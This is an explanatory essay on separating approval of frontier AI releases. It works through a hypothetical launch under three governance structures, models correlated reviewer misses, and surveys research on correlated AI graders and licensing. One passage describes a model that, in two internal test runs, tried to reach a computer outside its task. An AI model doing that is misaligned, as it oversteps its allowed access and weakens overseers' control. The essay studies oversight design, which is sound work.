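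## What separated approval would require of an AI release

Whether a doubt can delay a release depends on rules that a company has to write in advance. A hypothetical case helps show which rules matter.

### A launch on Thursday

An AI developer plans to launch a model on Thursday. Its rules require the safeguards to block at least 99 percent of dangerous requests. In the final test, staff sent the model 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons, and it gave eight plainly dangerous answers. It also gave seven answers that the graders could not agree on, because each contained part of a procedure but left out a step. The model passes with 99.2 percent blocked if those seven answers don't count as dangerous, but fails with 98.5 percent if they do.

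The safety lead wants two more weeks for biologists to find out whether a novice could fill in the missing steps. The head of product, who is responsible for the launch date, thinks the safeguards are working because they cut the model off before it finished its answers. Both views are reasonable. A competitor expects to release a similar model next week.

Suppose the company has an advisory group that the chief executive can overrule, roughly as OpenAI does. The chief executive set the 99 percent threshold on the group's advice. The group recommends a delay, but the chief executive reads the seven answers, decides they don't count, and launches on Thursday. Nobody records a waiver, because on the chief executive's reading the model met the requirement. The chief executive accepts the residual risk. The safety lead can complain to the board, but the launch doesn't have to wait for a reply.

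The chief executive may well be right about the seven answers, and everyone knows who is responsible if the decision is wrong. But the person who most wants the launch also decided what the requirement meant. The company could improve this process with little effort by requiring the chief executive to explain the decision to the board in writing before the launch.

Suppose the company has a technical authority whose refusal only the board can reverse. The authority set the threshold and ruled before the test that disputed answers count as dangerous until someone shows they are harmless. The model therefore fails, and the head of product asks for a waiver. The authority refuses a full launch but offers a smaller one to 200 vetted customers, with biology questions blocked, while the biologists do their work. If the head of product agrees, the chief executive accepts the residual risk of the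 smaller launch.

If the head of product doesn't agree, the dispute goes to the board, and the model stays unreleased until the board rules. The directors may know little biology, so they need to hear from both sides and perhaps from an outside expert. If they reverse the refusal, they have granted the waiver themselves, and the minutes will record that. The chief executive must still accept the residual risk.

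This arrangement works only if the directors can meet within days and the chief executive cannot dismiss or reassign the head of the technical authority. The software that serves the model must also block any version the authority has not approved.

In a third version of the company, the chief executive and the safety lead must both sign. They agreed on the threshold and filed it with a regulator. A waiver needs both signatures, and both accept the residual risk. The safety lead refuses to sign, so the model does not launch on Thursday. The company must tell the regulator about the dissent within a day. The regulator can ask for the test records but cannot decide the dispute.

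This third arrangement has no appeal process, so the chief executive and the safety lead could stay deadlocked for months. The chief executive might be tempted to replace the safety lead with someone more agreeable. Reporting disagreements to the regulator makes that riskier, because officials would see a new person sign days after the old one refused. But a safety lead might then keep small doubts private to avoid involving the government. The company could reduce this problem by reporting only disagreements that remain on the planned launch date. It could also let the board break a deadlock.

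| | Advisory group | Technical authority | Two signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the threshold | Chief executive, on the group's advice | Technical authority | Both signatories |
| Grants a waiver | Chief executive | Technical authority, or the board on appeal | Both signatories |
| Accepts the risk | Chief executive | Chief executive, once the authority or board has agreed | Both signatories |
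| Hears an appeal | Nobody before launch | Board, while the release waits | Nobody; the regulator is told |
| Result on Thursday | Full launch | Small launch or none | No launch |

### The same model inside the company

Two months earlier, the company had to decide whether its own programmers could use the model. Biology questions mattered less then than two of the 400 test runs, in which the model had tried to reach a computer outside its task. Both attempts might have been clumsy debugging.

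With only an advisory group, the chief executive sets the threshold, waives it and accepts the risk. The question might not even come up, because the head of research could let 30 colleagues try the model without calling it a deployment. Under separated approval, a technical authority could set a threshold of no unexplained attempts and then waive it for 20 programmers on machines without internet access. The chief executive would accept the risk, and the board would hear any appeal. Since researchers want new tools quickly, two or three directors might have to be available to rule on appeals within 48 hours.

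If the company requires two signatures, the two signatories again set the threshold, grant any waiver and accept the risk, and nobody is left to hear an appeal. Telling the regulator is more useful for internal deployment than for a launch. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that internal systems could have unusually broad permissions while remaining out of regulators' sight.

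*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier AI much as the FAA certifies airplanes, also names unsanctioned internal use as a major challenge. Under the proposal, a regulator would have to authorize training any model above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. Someone would therefore have had to define what counted as a dangerous partial answer long before the launch.

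### When a second reviewer helps

Separating approval is worth the trouble only if the second reviewer catches flaws that the first one misses. Suppose a model has a fatal flaw, and each of two reviewers would miss it with probability 0.2. Either can stop the release, so the flaw gets through only if both miss it. If their mistakes are independent, the probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, compared with 0.2 for a single reviewer.

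But both reviewers may have relied on the same faulty test. Let β be the share of each reviewer's misses that have a common cause, one that fools both people at once. A handbook from the NRC describes this approach, the beta factor model, for failures of nuclear plant equipment. The probability that both reviewers miss the flaw is then about:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here βp is the chance that both reviewers miss the flaw for a common reason, and the squared term is the chance that they miss it separately. If half the misses have a common cause (β = 0.5), the result is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11. The second reviewer still helps, but the flaw gets through nearly three times as often as with independent reviewers.

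A third reviewer who shares the common cause would lower the figure only from 0.11 to 0.101. Giving the original two reviewers evidence that overlaps less, so that β falls to 0.25, would lower it to about 0.07. A company that can fund only one improvement should therefore usually buy a second test rather than hire a third reviewer to read the results of the first.

The formula assumes that the reviewers are equally good, that a common cause always fools both, and that neither is less careful because the other is there. If β is 0.5 and each reviewer misses 34 percent of flaws instead of 20 because a colleague is also checking, the pair does no better than one reviewer working alone. The NRC's own risk models use a more detailed method that allows for causes that disable only some parts of a group. Its handbook suggests the simpler model for cases with little data, such as AI release reviews.

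Vetoes also stop sound releases. If two reviewers each wrongly stop 10 percent of sound releases, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent. If half of each reviewer's wrong stops have a common cause, such as shared evidence, the figure is about 15 percent. Shared evidence therefore reduces the number of additional sound releases that a second veto stops, but it also makes that veto less useful.

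Whether the trade is worth making depends on how common fatal flaws are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned releases have one. A single reviewer lets through about four of the 20 and wrongly stops 98 of the 980 sound models. With a second reviewer and β = 0.5, about two flawed models get through, and the two reviewers wrongly stop about 186 sound ones if those errors are independent. The second reviewer therefore causes nearly 50 needless delays for each additional flawed release prevented. That trade is well worth making if the flaw could kill thousands of people and the delay lasts two weeks, but clearly not if the flaw is an embarrassing answer.

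In a study of second checks in hospital care, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to children. The nurses nearly always double-checked when the rules required it, but rarely did so independently. Often the second nurse was "primed", for example by hearing the first nurse's answer before working out their own. Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single check. A double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

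Other studies have had mixed results. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. But a systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found only three good studies, only one of which showed a significant reduction in errors. A safety lead who first sees a test result in the product team's slides is primed in much the same way, so it would be better to show them the raw answers first.

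An AI developer that uses several models as graders may get fewer independent reviews than it has models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Because the models tended to make the same mistakes, they were worth about two independent judges. On one set of questions, they were right 91 percent of the time when all nine agreed. Independent judges of the same ability would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

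Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that errors overlapped more among the most accurate frontier models they tested. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Neither paper gives a value of β for release reviews, which involve different questions and usually some humans, but the findings suggest that the company should not be very reassured when nine AI graders agree that the seven partial answers are harmless.

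Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, propose "layered authorization", in which actions with graver consequences need stronger checks that are less likely to fail for the same reason. They also want reviewers to have enough information and to be able to refuse in practice. In the invented case, the company would ask biologists to test the partial answers rather than ask another manager to read the same grades.

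### Licensing by score

Regulators could also make the decision themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they might eventually authorize releases based on independent tests. If the evidence fell short, they could require more tests, safeguards or training.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes making the decision by formula. Each planned use of an AI system would get separate scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The rules for that field and country set a minimum for each score. In high-risk settings the system must meet every minimum, so excellent records cannot make up for an unreliable off switch. The system is then approved, approved with conditions or denied. An approved system gets a certificate that expires and that the authorities can revoke.

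For uses that affect human safety, the low end of each score's margin of error must also clear the minimum. Suppose the Thursday model scores 74 for risk, where higher is safer, with a range of 66 to 82. If the minimum is 70, the model fails because 66 is too low. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer and gives it a reason to pay for the biologists' study, which would narrow the range.

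But Saparning does not explain how to turn seven disputed answers into points out of 100. Whoever writes that conversion has most of the power, and people will argue over it just as they argued over the seven answers. Saparning's safeguard against fraud is also incomplete. It gives each document a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes, but a test report that was false from the start would still have a valid fingerprint.

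The scheme also suits a hospital's diagnostic software better than a frontier model, because it licenses one use in one place. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, would divide the authority, giving the organization that uses an AI system the final say over particular actions, such as whether an agent may change a patient's record, because that organization bears the consequences. Wang still accepts strong controls at the developer level for dangerous capabilities. A hospital, for example, could hardly judge whether a model would help someone else build a weapon.

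### Staff, delay and competition

Few people understand frontier models well enough to overrule their developers, and most of those who do are already building models themselves. An authority with a veto but little knowledge would either approve every release or block the wrong ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Research on high-reliability organizations, such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, also supports giving a decision to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank.

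But the people who know most about a model may not know most about its dangers. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, an essay on whether AI companies could learn from that research, points out that the best AI designers may not be good at thinking about security. Settling the Thursday dispute requires biologists, and many of them work outside AI companies. An authority could also borrow engineers from other projects. They would share many of the company's assumptions, so β would not be zero, but they would not be responsible for this launch date.

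A shortage of reviewers is a good reason to limit the veto to a few decisions. An authority of ten people could not properly review every small update, but it might manage to review the releases that could cause severe harm.

Competition is harder to answer, because a delay may protect few people if a rival releases an equally dangerous model next week. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023) adds that researchers who dislike a pause can leave for a less careful company. A manager with idle staff will also feel pressure to restart a paused project.

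A company can reduce these drawbacks by requiring the board to rule within five days, offering a smaller launch in the meantime, and telling staff in advance what they will do during a hold. It also needs a faster approval process for changes that improve safety. If a model already in use has a serious security flaw, for example, waiting two weeks to approve the fix could do more harm than the review prevents. Somebody outside the product team would have to decide what counts as a fix, because the team might otherwise label every launch a fix to get faster approval.

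Separated approval at one company does not prevent a less careful rival from releasing first. A rule binding all developers could, but it would require comparable standards for acceptable risk, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved. A company acting alone therefore has a fair argument against vetoing a release over small or easily reversible risks. The argument is weaker for a severe danger that the rival's model may not share. The company should at least check whether the rival's model poses the same danger before citing the rival as a reason to release.

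### Responsibility and capture

Two approvers may each rely on the other. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, political scientist Scott Sagan examined a similar problem at nuclear sites, where adding guards might reduce security. Guards can share a weakness, leave the work to one another, or take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of these three ideas.

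A company can limit this by having each person sign for something different. In the invented case, the technical authority could sign that the model met the requirement or that the waiver was justified, and the chief executive could sign that the remaining risk was worth taking. If the model then helped somebody make a weapon, an investigator would know whom to ask about the seven answers. It would be harder to know if both people had signed the same statement, "this model is safe". This favors the technical authority over the two-signature arrangement as described above.

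Wang uses the phrase "authority without consequence" for developers who control how other organizations use AI. A technical authority could have a similar problem. It loses nothing when a useful product is late, so it may refuse approval too often. But a chief executive doesn't bear most of the consequences of a biological attack either. Letting both sides appeal to the board is a reasonable compromise, provided the directors sometimes side with each.

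The person with the veto may also come to see things as the product team does, especially if the chief executive controls their pay or next job, so the board should appoint the head of the technical authority for a fixed term. According to a former biology lab worker cited in the 2023 essay, lab leaders argue for the lowest safety category they can. AI managers would have the same incentive, so the technical authority should decide which releases need review.

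Moving the veto outside the company would not remove the danger. Saparning expects whoever runs the scoring system to gain a strong market position, and cites Boeing's control of certification work with the FAA as an example, though after MCAS that example is better read as a warning.

### Borrowed rituals

Critics can accept all these repairs and still doubt that the structure suits AI. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* points out that nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and hospitals repeat much the same work and soon learn of their mistakes, while feedback in AI research is much slower and less clear. The author thought that designing new airplanes might be a closer comparison, but had not found research on how that works.

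Even with good feedback, change can be slow. One American hospital group reported reducing serious safety events to zero, but it took about nine years, and the essay leaves open whether the figure is credible. An AI developer that set up a technical authority today would have to make many release decisions before the new habits were established.

In the meantime, people may follow the procedure without doing the thinking. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that its governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts beneath formal compliance. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* notes that nurses can record a double-check that was not independent. An AI company could collect every signature for a launch without anyone asking a biologist about the seven answers.

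This is a good reason not to copy an entire safety system from another industry, but a weaker objection to separating the powers, since a chief executive can misread a test whether or not the field has good feedback. Without feedback, though, a company may not notice that its technical authority has become useless, because three years without refusing a release could mean either that the models were excellent or that nobody looked closely.

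The company could get some feedback on its reviewers by planting known flaws in test models. Suppose it plants 50 and each of two reviewers misses ten, including six that both miss. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about two. By the earlier formula, more than half of their misses have a common cause, so the company should give them more separate evidence before it adds a third reviewer. Real flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones, so the reviewers probably miss a larger share of them.
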